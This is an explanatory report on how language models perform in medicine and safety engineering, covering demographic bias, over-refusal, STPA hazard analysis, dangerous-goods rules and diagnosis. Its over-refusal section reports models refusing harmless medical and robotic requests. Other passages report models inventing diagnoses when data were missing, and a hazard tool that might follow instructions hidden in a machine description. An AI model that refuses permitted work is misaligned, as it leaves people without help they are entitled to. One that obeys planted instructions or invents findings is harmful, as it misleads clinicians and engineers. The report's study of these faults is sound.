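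Models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer is not always a sign of bias. Young and Matthews cite a clinical agent that chose a different action in 8.7% of repeats, and in 17.9% when the decision involved controlled drugs. Testers call this variation the noise floor, and a group's effect has to exceed it to be evidence of bias. Aljohani and colleagues reduced the variation by turning off random sampling.

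A model can give the same answer for every demographic group and still be wrong. For example, a model that rated every child's urgency as 3 would be consistent across groups, however sick each child was. In Young and Matthews' tests, Llama 3.2 3B rated pain identically for every race and sex on six cases. On a second set of cases, it chose the higher of two opioid doses more than 90% of the time, although a clinical expert had always chosen the lower. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also treats accuracy and stability across groups as separate properties, so a hospital has to test both.

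### Emergency cases

The best-known test of this kind is Omar, Soffer and colleagues' *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024). They used 500 artificial emergency cases, each with one unlabelled version and 23 versions with labels such as "Black", "high-income" or "unhoused". Nine models from 2024 answered four questions about every version. The table shows changes in a model's average score compared with the unlabelled version.

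| Decision | Models with significant differences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 2 of 9 | Gemma 2 9B: +3.0% for homeless patients |
| Further tests | 4 of 9 | Qwen 2 72B: +7.4% for high-income patients |
| Level of treatment, from outpatient to intensive care | 7 of 9 | Phi 3.5 mini: +13.6% for homeless patients |
| Mental-health assessment | 9 of 9 | GPT-4o: +73.3% for homeless patients |

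Two physicians reviewed the cases in which a label had led most of the models to recommend a mental-health assessment, and they found no clinical reason for one. One patient had hurt their back lifting a heavy box. The labels that changed the models' answers in that case included "heterosexual", so merely mentioning sexuality had some effect. But the models recommended assessments about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual ones, which suggests that the group mattered too.

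A study published in Nature Medicine in April 2025 tested language models on 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients. This difference could cause physical harm if a low-income patient with a serious illness goes without a scan.

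In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, tested GPT-5 and found no improvement on GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

A later study, *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026), gave twelve models 100 cases of dizziness and found the largest effects in the opposite direction. When the diagnosis was unclear, the models referred homeless patients for mental-health care 7.7 percentage points less often than patients with no sociodemographic label, and Black transgender women 12.2 points less often. Because the direction of the bias differs between studies, a hospital cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment. Clearer diagnostic information reduced the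 differences, so completing the record before asking the model is a more promising remedy.

Missing information can also lead a model to rely on stereotypes. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that when researchers asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini about medical images but left the images out, the models invented diagnoses in 18% of cases. The models based these diagnoses on assumptions about the patient's demographic group.

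### Race, sex and pain relief

Young and Matthews tested 17 models in November 2026, some with several settings, and compared their answers for seven combinations of race and sex with those for a white man. Of 1,386 comparisons, only 25 passed the usual 5% threshold, though chance alone could produce dozens, and none survived correction for the number of comparisons. On 50 cases written by a clinician, no group's average pain rating differed from the white man's by more than 0.17 points out of 10. The opioid results were less precise, so gaps of up to about 16 percentage points remain possible in some comparisons.

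Half of the tests identified patients only by name, which could have exposed a bias that explicit labels hid, but no difference remained significant after correction in these tests either. They also show why one name per group is not enough. On the six cases the researchers wrote, Gemma 3 12B gave its lowest average pain rating to Greg Baker, while Todd Walsh, the other white man, received about the same rating as everyone else. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker's name for white men, they might have concluded that the model rated white men's pain lower.

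The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's race or sex did. Depending on the model and its settings, 6% to 93% of answers gave the same white man the high dose.

These results do not contradict Omar and colleagues, whose largest effects involved housing, sexuality and mental-health referrals. Young and Matthews also cite an audit of emergency triage in which homelessness, drug use and psychiatric history changed patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. Developers may have worked harder on racial bias than on other kinds. None of these studies tested the flagship models of late 2026.

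ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service, also showed no significant racial difference in triage. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it underestimated urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. With only about 110 answers per group, the true rate for Black patients could be anywhere from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients. Reliably detecting a 2.7-point gap would take roughly 2,800 independent cases per group.

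The same test showed a larger danger for patients of every race. In 52% of answers about emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. All of these answers concerned two conditions, severe asthma and a complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency of four textbook emergencies, including stroke.

### When a difference is medically justified

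Some personal details should change a model's answer. A 25-year-old woman with lower abdominal pain may need a pregnancy test, and sickle cell disease is more common in people of African descent. A fair test for bias must therefore separate such medical reasons from prejudice. One of Young and Matthews' cases was a sickle cell crisis, so they repeated the analysis without it and reached the same conclusions.

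Aljohani and colleagues hold that race, language, insurance and income should not change a child's urgency rating unless they affect how ill the child is. But their test also included details that could reasonably worry a nurse, such as a hospital stay for a related complaint within the past month, so some of the rating changes they counted may reflect good judgement.

Group averages are a weaker justification. Omar, Soffer and colleagues acknowledge that depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and homeless people. That might justify asking about it somewhat more often, but not screening every patient with a given label regardless of why they came to hospital.

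A safety target also has to hold for each group. Suppose 5% of patients need an interpreter, and a model fails one in 100 of them but no other patients. Its overall failure rate is one in 2,000, which would meet a target of one in 1,000, but patients who need an interpreter face ten times the permitted risk. Showing that each of eight groups meets the target would take about 3,000 trials per group without a failure, or 24,000 in all.

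### Toxic language

Toxic language matters less than the other faults in most safety-critical work because it mainly harms people's dignity. An insult in a hazard list would offend the engineer but would not change any pressure limit.

Most current measurements come from prompts that try to provoke abuse. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, gave 21 open models prompts containing hate speech about different groups. Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful text in at most about 0.2% of its answers for any group. Airavata, a smaller project's model for Indian languages, did so in 9.0% of its answers to prompts about mental disability. Users who are not trying to provoke a model should see such text less often.

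The danger is greater on a crisis line or in messages to patients. Someone with suicidal thoughts who gets a contemptuous reply may stop asking for help, and a patient who feels insulted may not come back for treatment. Polite replies can also fail these people. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis-line number. The banner appeared in all 16 runs for a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none of the 16 when the prompt also included normal laboratory results. Ten of the 14 descriptions of suicidal patients never triggered the banner.

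According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, GPT-5's score on a new mental-health test rose from 0.273 to 0.926 between the versions of 15 August and 3 October 2025. The ChatGPT Health results came a few months later, so a model's good score does not guarantee that a product built on that model will respond properly.

Demeaning language in a patient's notes can also affect treatment. Young and Matthews cite an audit in which stigmatising language in a single sentence led models to recommend less aggressive care. If a model's summary describes someone in severe pain as "drug-seeking", the next model or doctor to read it may undertreat the pain.

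### Refusing legitimate questions

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that sound similar, an error known as over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking how to kill a Python process. Hu, Zhang and colleagues write that over-refusal occurs when a model overestimates the probability of harm, often because of a single word.

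Safety-critical work often uses words that can lead a model to refuse a question. A nurse may need to know the lethal dose of morphine, and an engineer may need to know which cleaning products release chlorine when mixed. If the model refuses, the engineer knows that the answer is missing and can look elsewhere, but software that compiles a hazard list automatically might leave that hazard out.

Refusals of ordinary medical questions are now very rare. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models in nine languages, and GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. However, it counted only responses that gave no useful information as refusals, so it would not have counted Claude Opus's warning to the *IatroBench* patient who was running out of a sedative.

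Models refuse harmless requests much more often when the task involves physical action or the wording sounds dangerous. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) had 72 models control a robot that assists patients. On average they refused 11.9% of harmless instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Al Hasan and Biswas used prompts from *OR-Bench* (2024), a collection of 80,000 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and found refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%.

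Across the 21 models that Al Hasan and Biswas tested, how often a model refused harmless requests had almost no correlation with how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). Airavata refused the most harmless requests, yet it still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B had low rates of both errors, at 0.80% and 0.16%. A hospital therefore does not have to accept frequent refusals to get a safe model.

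Over-refusal can also be a form of bias. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused 2% of questions in Zulu and none in English. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, apparently because it treated the mention as a warning sign.

A hospital can check for over-refusal by asking the same question twice, once in neutral words and once in alarming ones. "How much paracetamol damages the liver?" and "How much paracetamol is a toxic overdose?" should produce the same figures.

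## How well do models do hazard analysis and apply safety rules?

A model can write a long list of mostly valid hazards for a machine within minutes. Published trials reveal much less about which hazards it misses. Models answer many questions about written safety rules correctly, but are less reliable when they must combine several rules or judge how serious a risk is.

### STPA on an infusion pump

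Researchers have often tested models on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Older methods mostly look for parts that could fail, while STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. For example, an infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. If a nurse means to enter 5.0 ml an hour but enters 50, the pump delivers 50 ml an hour as designed, and the patient gets ten times the intended dose.

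Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, summarise the four steps in the method's handbook. Applied to the pump, they look like this (an invented analysis):

1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that people want to avoid, such as the patient's death. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions, such as the drug flowing too fast.
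2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part and what feedback comes back. The nurse sets the rate and the pump's software drives the motor. A sensor reports the pressure in the line to the software, and an alarm alerts the nurse.
3. Go through every control action and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four kinds of unsafe control action, shown in the table for the command that runs the motor.
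4. Write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. The nurse might ignore a genuine alarm, for instance, because the same pump has given false alarms all morning.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for the pump |
|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not start the motor, so the patient misses a drug that keeps their blood pressure up |
| Wrongly given | The software runs the motor while there is air in the line |
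| Wrongly timed | The software restarts the motor too late after a nurse changes the syringe |
| Wrong duration | The software keeps the motor running after the full dose has gone in |

Engineers then write a requirement to prevent each unsafe action. For example, the motor must stop as soon as a sensor detects air. A real analysis would go much further. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) adds slow detection of a blocked line, misleading alarms, staff under time pressure and patients who are unusually sensitive to the drug.

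Hazard analysis can be a lot of work even for a small system. Twenty control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions, and with four kinds of loss scenario for each, engineers may have to consider 320 scenarios. A tool that drafts these scenarios is therefore attractive.

### The first trials with ChatGPT

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a water heater. Each question named a control action and a way it could be unsafe, such as whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the water. They judged the answers themselves and found something correct and useful in 64% of them and an error in 59%. Incorrect statements made up about 11% of the words in the answers for the simplest heater and 36% for the most complex.

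Diemert and Weber had already thought of every possibility they asked about, so ChatGPT only had to judge whether each one was dangerous. The trial could not show whether ChatGPT would have found those possibilities itself.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to find unsafe control actions for a car's automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. They compared its lists with human experts' published analyses, and two independent teams of experts checked the results. Given a single instruction, ChatGPT missed some of the unsafe actions in the published analyses but found others that the experts had not listed. When people led it through STPA one step at a time, it found every unsafe action the experts had listed and more. It did best when experts also reviewed each answer before asking the next question.

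That last result was as much the experts' work as ChatGPT's, and it took the most time and skill. The published analyses may also have been in ChatGPT's training data.

### Fifty unsafe actions for an aircraft brake

Models have improved since 2023. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and a list of losses and hazards, and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. A group familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They judged 49 of the loss scenarios (98%) correct and useful.

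The 98% figure is too high. The list of hazards included some from other systems in the handbook, such as a satellite that cannot collect data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards like these. The judges marked all 22 as correct and useful, including a satellite communication error that would not help anyone design brakes. Without them, 27 useful scenarios remain, and some of those concern other parts of the aircraft, such as the autopilot.

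The experiment also found gaps in the experts' work. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had the model decide which hazards could lead to which losses in five examples from the handbook. The model found every link given there and proposed others that looked like mistakes, but some of these were right. For instance, the handbook did not link a bystander's exposure to radiation with physical injury to "a patient or nonpatient", although the exposure clearly leads to such injury.

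In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a second method without human help. Both models had weaknesses, though ChatGPT generally gave more comprehensive answers.

### What small trials can show

These trials show that a model can suggest hazards worth considering, including some that experts have missed, but they are a poor guide to how often it would be right about a new machine. With 39 valid items out of 50, the true share of valid items could plausibly be from 65% to 87%, and the uncertainty is larger than that range suggests because all 50 came from one prompt about one system.

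The share of valid items also doesn't measure omissions. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on models in safety engineering, ten of them on STPA. The recurring problems they found included missed rare hazards, duplicates, generic entries and weak protective measures.

Many of the papers used small or public examples, which a model may have seen in training. A manufacturer's new pump is a harder test because the facts that matter are in private design documents and complaint files. The review therefore recommends testing models on unpublished devices and comparing the results with an expert analysis. That comparison will be incomplete if the experts have missed something, as happened in the handbook.

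### Applying STPA to the tool itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that prevents one kind of omission. For every control action, ordinary software creates four slots, one for each kind of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. However, the model also draws the control structure, so any control action it leaves out of that structure gets no slots.

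The researchers ran the tool with five models on an infusion pump, an emergency brake and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o produced 45 unsafe actions per system on average and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. No safety engineers checked the lists, so nobody knows how many of the 183 were valid or how many important ones were missing from the 45. DeepSeek-V3's answer broke off for eight slots, and the tool entered "N/A" in each and left a trace in its log. An engineer who read only the finished table could take "N/A" to mean that the action was safe.

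Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool. A hazard tool can contribute to an accident, for example by emailing a report that still contains known errors or by following instructions hidden in the description of the machine. It can also fail to record which model generated which hazard. The researchers derived eight rules for such tools from these hazards, including logging every request and blocking reports with unresolved errors.

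They also tested whether models would arrive at the same eight rules when analysing the tool, but the models already had those rules in their instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered three. Without any such instructions, the two GPT models covered 4.7 on average over three runs, so the hazards are fairly easy to find. The researchers measured coverage by keyword search, which can miss a rule expressed in different words. The list of hazards is useful to anyone buying such a tool, regardless of the scores.

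### Judging how serious a hazard is

After finding a hazard, engineers have to decide how much protection it needs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, tested this on 3,000 cases from real car projects. All the cases concern the same malfunction, a car that accelerates when it should not, in different traffic, weather and road conditions. Certified engineers had rated three things for each case:

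- severity, or how badly people could be hurt
- exposure, or how often the situation arises
- controllability, or how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm.

A table in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, converts the three ratings into a safety class from A to D, or into "QM", which requires no special safety measures. A small mistake in one rating can change the class. With the highest severity and exposure, for example, rating controllability C1 instead of C2 lowers the class from C to B.

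Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were good at naming who was in danger but poor at explaining how the danger arose. Another model compared their answers with the engineers' answers and scored them from 0 to 1. Most scored above 0.9 for the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for the chain of events leading to the hazard. The models often left out details that made the situation dangerous. The paper calls their accounts plausible, which is compatible with the low scores because a generic account of a crash can sound plausible in any traffic.

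The models did badly on the safety class too, with a best accuracy of 53.3%. Some classes are much more common than others, so Wu, Wang and colleagues also averaged the F1 scores of the classes, giving rare ones equal weight. The best average was 0.261.

The most dangerous mistake is to decide that a hazard needs no special measures when it does. On average, the models made this mistake in 14.9% of the cases that the engineers had put in classes A to C. When they were prompted to write out their reasoning first, the average rate rose to 41.0%. For class C, the highest class in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

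Some of the disagreement must come from the ratings themselves, because controllability is a matter of judgement. But this ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the models' errors, because two engineers who reviewed the cases agreed on about 90% of the entries before settling the rest. They were reviewing existing ratings, though, which probably made agreement easier.

### Rules for dangerous goods at sea

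Models should be better at applying written rules than at hazard analysis, because someone has already decided what is safe. The International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code governs how ships carry explosives, flammable liquids, lithium batteries and other hazardous cargo. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), Thomas, Shum and colleagues wrote 1,678 questions about the code and tested 13 models on them in April and May 2026. The models had no web search in the main test. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on all four types of question.

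| Type of question | Questions | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 520 | 95.8% | 65.7% |
| Open answer | 360 | 86.5% | 59.1% |
| Looking up a substance's entry in the Code's list | 485 | 89.6% | 54.9% |
| Naming the part of the Code that contains the answer | 313 | 36.8% | 14.2% |

The averages include some small models that few companies would choose for this work, but even the best model gave the right stowage code for only 51.5% of substances in the lookup test, though it gave the right hazard class for all of them. Stowage codes specify where on the ship the cargo may go, for example away from heat or living quarters. On the multiple-choice questions, the models averaged about 50% on stowage and on keeping incompatible goods apart, compared with 82% to 85% on the easiest topics, such as classification. Mistakes in these two areas can put flammable cargo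 next to a heat source, or put two chemicals that react with each other side by side.

Thomas and colleagues suspect that the training text rarely contains these details, partly because the Code is sold rather than freely available. The web search results fit that explanation, since search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's lookup score from 32.2% to 81.9%. On average, however, the three small models tested with search did no better on the multiple-choice questions. Errors in finding an entry are therefore easier to fix than errors in working out what several provisions mean together.

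The low scores for naming the right part of the Code matter because a careful user would check an answer against the part the model names. A model given the text of the Code would probably do much better, but it would need the right edition. From 1 January 2027 shippers may use a new edition while the current one remains valid, so for a year two different answers to the same question could both be correct.

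Several of the researchers work for NCB Hazcheck, which sells software that checks dangerous-goods shipments, so the company benefits if people distrust chatbots. It keeps the questions private to stop developers from training on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking them. The scores for open answers are rough because a model assigned them, and two experts accepted only 74% and 71% of a sample of its assessments.

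Models have also struggled with laboratory safety. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, published in January 2026, tests models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. Thomas and colleagues report that no model in that study exceeded 70% accuracy in identifying hazards, though all the models tested are now nearly a year old or older.

### Several raised readings at once

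*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 60 sets of sensor readings and gave them the limit for each sensor. When a single reading was over its limit, the models recognised this at least 97.5% of the time, even when carbon monoxide was at 70.7 parts per million and the limit was 70. In 20 other cases, several readings were high but each was below its limit. The models usually called these conditions safe, which Iqbal counts as a failure to warn.

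The argument for a warning rests on a formula for combined exposure, which adds up each concentration C as a fraction of its limit L:

E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

If E is above 1, the combination may be harmful even though no single substance exceeds its limit. One case had carbon monoxide at 56 ppm (limit 70), carbon dioxide at 1,640 ppm (limit 2,000), fine dust at 44 micrograms per cubic metre (limit 55) and organic vapours at 810 parts per billion (limit 1,000):

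E = 0.80 + 0.82 + 0.80 + 0.81 = 3.23

But the formula applies only to substances that harm the body in similar ways. If two solvents both dull the nervous system and each is at 60% of its limit, E is 1.2 and action is needed. Carbon monoxide stops the blood from carrying oxygen, whereas fine dust inflames the lungs, so a sum that includes both has no clear meaning. Iqbal states this condition but still adds the two together. In cases that also involve heat, noise or vibration, the expected warning is based on Iqbal's interpretation of good practice, which no industrial hygienist has checked.

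The limits are also doubtful. Iqbal says that NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, considers carbon monoxide immediately dangerous at 70 ppm. NIOSH actually sets that level at 1,200 ppm and recommends an average of at most 35 ppm over a working day. Someone who breathed 56 ppm all day would therefore need protection, whatever the other sensors showed. The best answer would have questioned the limit in the prompt.

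The automatic scores make these results harder to interpret. In these 20 cases, the models scored between 0% and 29% for comparing each reading with its limit. But Iqbal reports that they correctly listed every sensor as within range, so the scoring program apparently marked correct answers wrong. DeepSeek also scored 59% for recommending the right actions, which is hard to reconcile with a general failure to warn.

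The benchmark therefore suggests that a model given readings and limits will often only compare them one by one, but it does not show that the models missed 20 real dangers. Where the combined formula applies, a plant can use ordinary software to calculate E and raise the alarm.

### How much the wording matters

When these studies changed the form of a request, the results often changed too. None of them tested what happens when two engineers ask the same question in their own words.

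One sentence in a prompt can keep whole categories of danger out of a model's answer. Diemert and Weber told ChatGPT that there were no dangerous events other than the ones they had listed. In early trials without that sentence, its answers included others, such as the water in the tank freezing. An engineer who copies a prompt containing such a sentence from an earlier project could exclude a hazard without noticing.

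The length of a description also affects how many unsafe actions a model lists. When Tetteh and colleagues described the same tool in 66, 227 and 490 words, without adding any components, the model listed 60, 48 and 80. Repeating the analysis with the same description usually changed the number by only 2% to 3%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. In another test they made 20 requests that invited bad practice, such as inventing a safety standard. Detailed instructions for doing STPA properly raised the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made no clear difference.

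The dangerous-goods test allows a rougher comparison between questions with and without a list of possible answers. Without the list, Qwen3.6's score fell from 60.2% to 36.2%, but Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 72.1% to 78.8% at its highest reasoning setting. The researchers dropped 160 questions that made no sense without the options and graded the rest differently, so the change in wording explains only part of the differences in score. In Iqbal's test, GPT-4o scored 76% when readings were given in prose and 60% when they were in a table. The other four models showed no significant difference, and the faulty scoring makes GPT-4o's result uncertain.

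Qi and colleagues asked ChatGPT about 38 control actions, once with a general prompt and once with a template that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action. The template raised the share of correct answers by 6 percentage points, but the general prompt correctly identified 1.5 more unsafe actions per control action. The general prompt is better for a first list, because an engineer can cross out the wrong entries.

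## Do models err more than the people they would replace, and can people catch the errors?

People have these faults too. Doctors overlook allergies, nurses misplace decimal points, and experts leave hazards off their lists. In 2014 Singh, Meyer and Thomas estimated that about 5% of American adults, or 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care every year. Fox and colleagues audited clinicians' notes and found that every one differed materially from the consultation it described. A model therefore doesn't need to be faultless, because using one that errs less than the people who do the work now would save lives.

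### Models against doctors

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in Science in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, beat doctors. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

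MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likeliest diagnoses, another picks tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two veto expensive tests that would reveal little and check the panel's work. All the patients were simulated, and Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, explain the procedure:

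1. The doctor or the program reads two or three sentences about the patient, for example that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding near a tonsil.
2. The doctor or program then asks questions, orders specific tests or commits to a final diagnosis.
3. A language model called the Gatekeeper, which has the full case file, reveals each finding only in reply to a specific request. If the file lacks a requested result, the Gatekeeper invents one that fits the case.
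4. Another model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the treatment would stay largely the same.

Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged only eight as possible problems. The scoring model's scores mostly matched those of doctors, and where they differed, the model's were usually too strict. But the test was harder on the doctors than real practice. The journal's cases are difficult, and a generalist would normally ask colleagues or refer such a patient to a specialist. Microsoft did not test specialist teams. The emergency cases are a better guide to ordinary work, and the gap was smaller on those, though still 33 points.

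The Gatekeeper also answers in clinical language and forgets nothing. In KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story, Dominic King of Microsoft criticises multiple-choice tests of medical AI: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." His criticism also applies to the Gatekeeper, which answers questions more neatly than any patient. Microsoft plans to try its diagnostic system on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

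Another study, published in Science in April 2026, used real hospital records. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a preview version of OpenAI's 2024 model o1 outperformed practising physicians using only the written documentation. Human Progress, quoting Science's news report, says the model got the diagnosis right or very nearly right in about 67% of early emergency cases, compared with 50% to 55% for physicians. Newer models would probably do better. David Reich of Mount Sinai, who was not involved in the study, told The Public's Radio that reaching a tricky final diagnosis does not necessarily reflect how real clinical medicine works.

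Models have done less well at interviewing patients. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with 8 experts and 14 trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. The trainees scored 27 points higher than the best specialised medical model on objective measures of competence, and the experts scored 37 points higher than that model. But the best models matched or beat the experts on subjective ratings of empathy, diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment.

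The case for models is therefore strong for diagnosis from written information, at least when the alternative is a single generalist. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues also found that the best models gave safer advice than generalist physicians. The case is harder to make for hazard analysis, because trials such as *SAFARI* use the engineers' own ratings as the answer key, so a model cannot outscore the engineers even if its judgement is better.

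### What an average hides

A model can make fewer errors than a doctor but cause more deaths. Suppose the doctor gets 20 diagnoses in 100 wrong and one of those errors is fatal, while the model gets 10 wrong and three are fatal (invented figures). MAI-DxO's score cannot rule this out, because it counts every diagnosis rated below 4 as equally wrong. A 3 means the right kind of disease with a major error, while a 1 means that acting on the diagnosis would probably harm the patient. Two systems that both score 83% could differ greatly in how many 1s they produce.

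Hospitals also have defences against familiar human errors. Pharmacists know that tired doctors misplace decimal points, so they look out for doses ten times too high. Few pharmacists would expect a program to mistake hydrocortisone for cortisone, and the resulting dose looks plausible.

A model can also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. Suppose 2,000 hospitals each operate on two patients a year who once had bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can make high oxygen levels dangerous. If staff overlook the old treatment 10% of the time, 400 of these 4,000 patients are at risk. If every hospital uses the same summarising tool and it always leaves out old chemotherapy, all 4,000 are at risk unless someone finds the treatment another way. If the tool writes 10 million summaries a year, these errors affect only 0.04% of them, and with two such patients a year, no hospital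 would easily notice the pattern. Once someone does find the fault, though, a single correction to the shared tool fixes it in every hospital.

### When the advice is wrong

The usual protection against these errors is to have a person review the model's output. This works only if the reviewer notices the errors, which is less likely because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A doctor may act on wrong advice, or may fail to act because the machine gave no warning, for example when a summary leaves out an allergy.

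Researchers measure automation bias by giving people wrong advice. In a 2023 JAMA study by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians judged why patients in written cases had acute respiratory failure. The advice came from a program that read chest X-rays, not from a language model. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without advice. The program's normal advice raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while deliberately biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased version diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Showing some clinicians which parts of the X-ray the program had relied on did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

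Qazi and colleagues ran a similar trial in Pakistan in 2025 with advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six cases. Half could consult the model's unaltered advice, and the other half could consult advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. The average scores were 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the errors. If the three cases without planted errors were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 23 percentage points. The trial was small, but it suggests that training alone does not protect doctors from wrong advice.

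Wrong advice was far more common in these trials than it should be in a hospital. Errors may be harder for reviewers to catch in practice, because it is difficult to stay alert for something that rarely happens. If one summary in 1,000 contains a dangerous error and a doctor reads 40 a day, the doctor will read one such summary every 25 working days on average.

The share of errors that reviewers must catch depends on the target:

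remaining error rate = model's error rate × (1 − share caught)

If 2% of summaries contain a dangerous error and the hospital will tolerate 0.1%, reviewers have to catch 95% of the errors. A reviewer who misses one in ten, as HSE usually assumes operators do, would leave dangerous errors in 0.2% of summaries, twice the limit.

Reviewers may also reject good advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. In another study it cites, doctors with a language model did only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Adding a person can therefore lower average accuracy. Review may still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are more dangerous than the ones it adds,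 so a hospital needs to measure both.

### When good advice does not get through

Bean and colleagues found an even larger loss in their own experiment with members of the public. They randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to use one of three models from 2024 or whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant read up to two medical scenarios, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

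| | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Models in conversation with participants | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participants' final answers | less than 34.5% |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used a model. If 33% of the people with a model named one, about 46% of the control group would have. Participants with a model chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. The models alone averaged 56.3%. *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* gives higher figures for the same experiment, but these appear to be the average number of relevant conditions named rather than the share of people who named one.

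Some of the information never reached the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message left out facts the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

Participants also struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in the end, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

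The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice from a model to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Another participant got part of an American phone number and advice to call the Australian emergency line.

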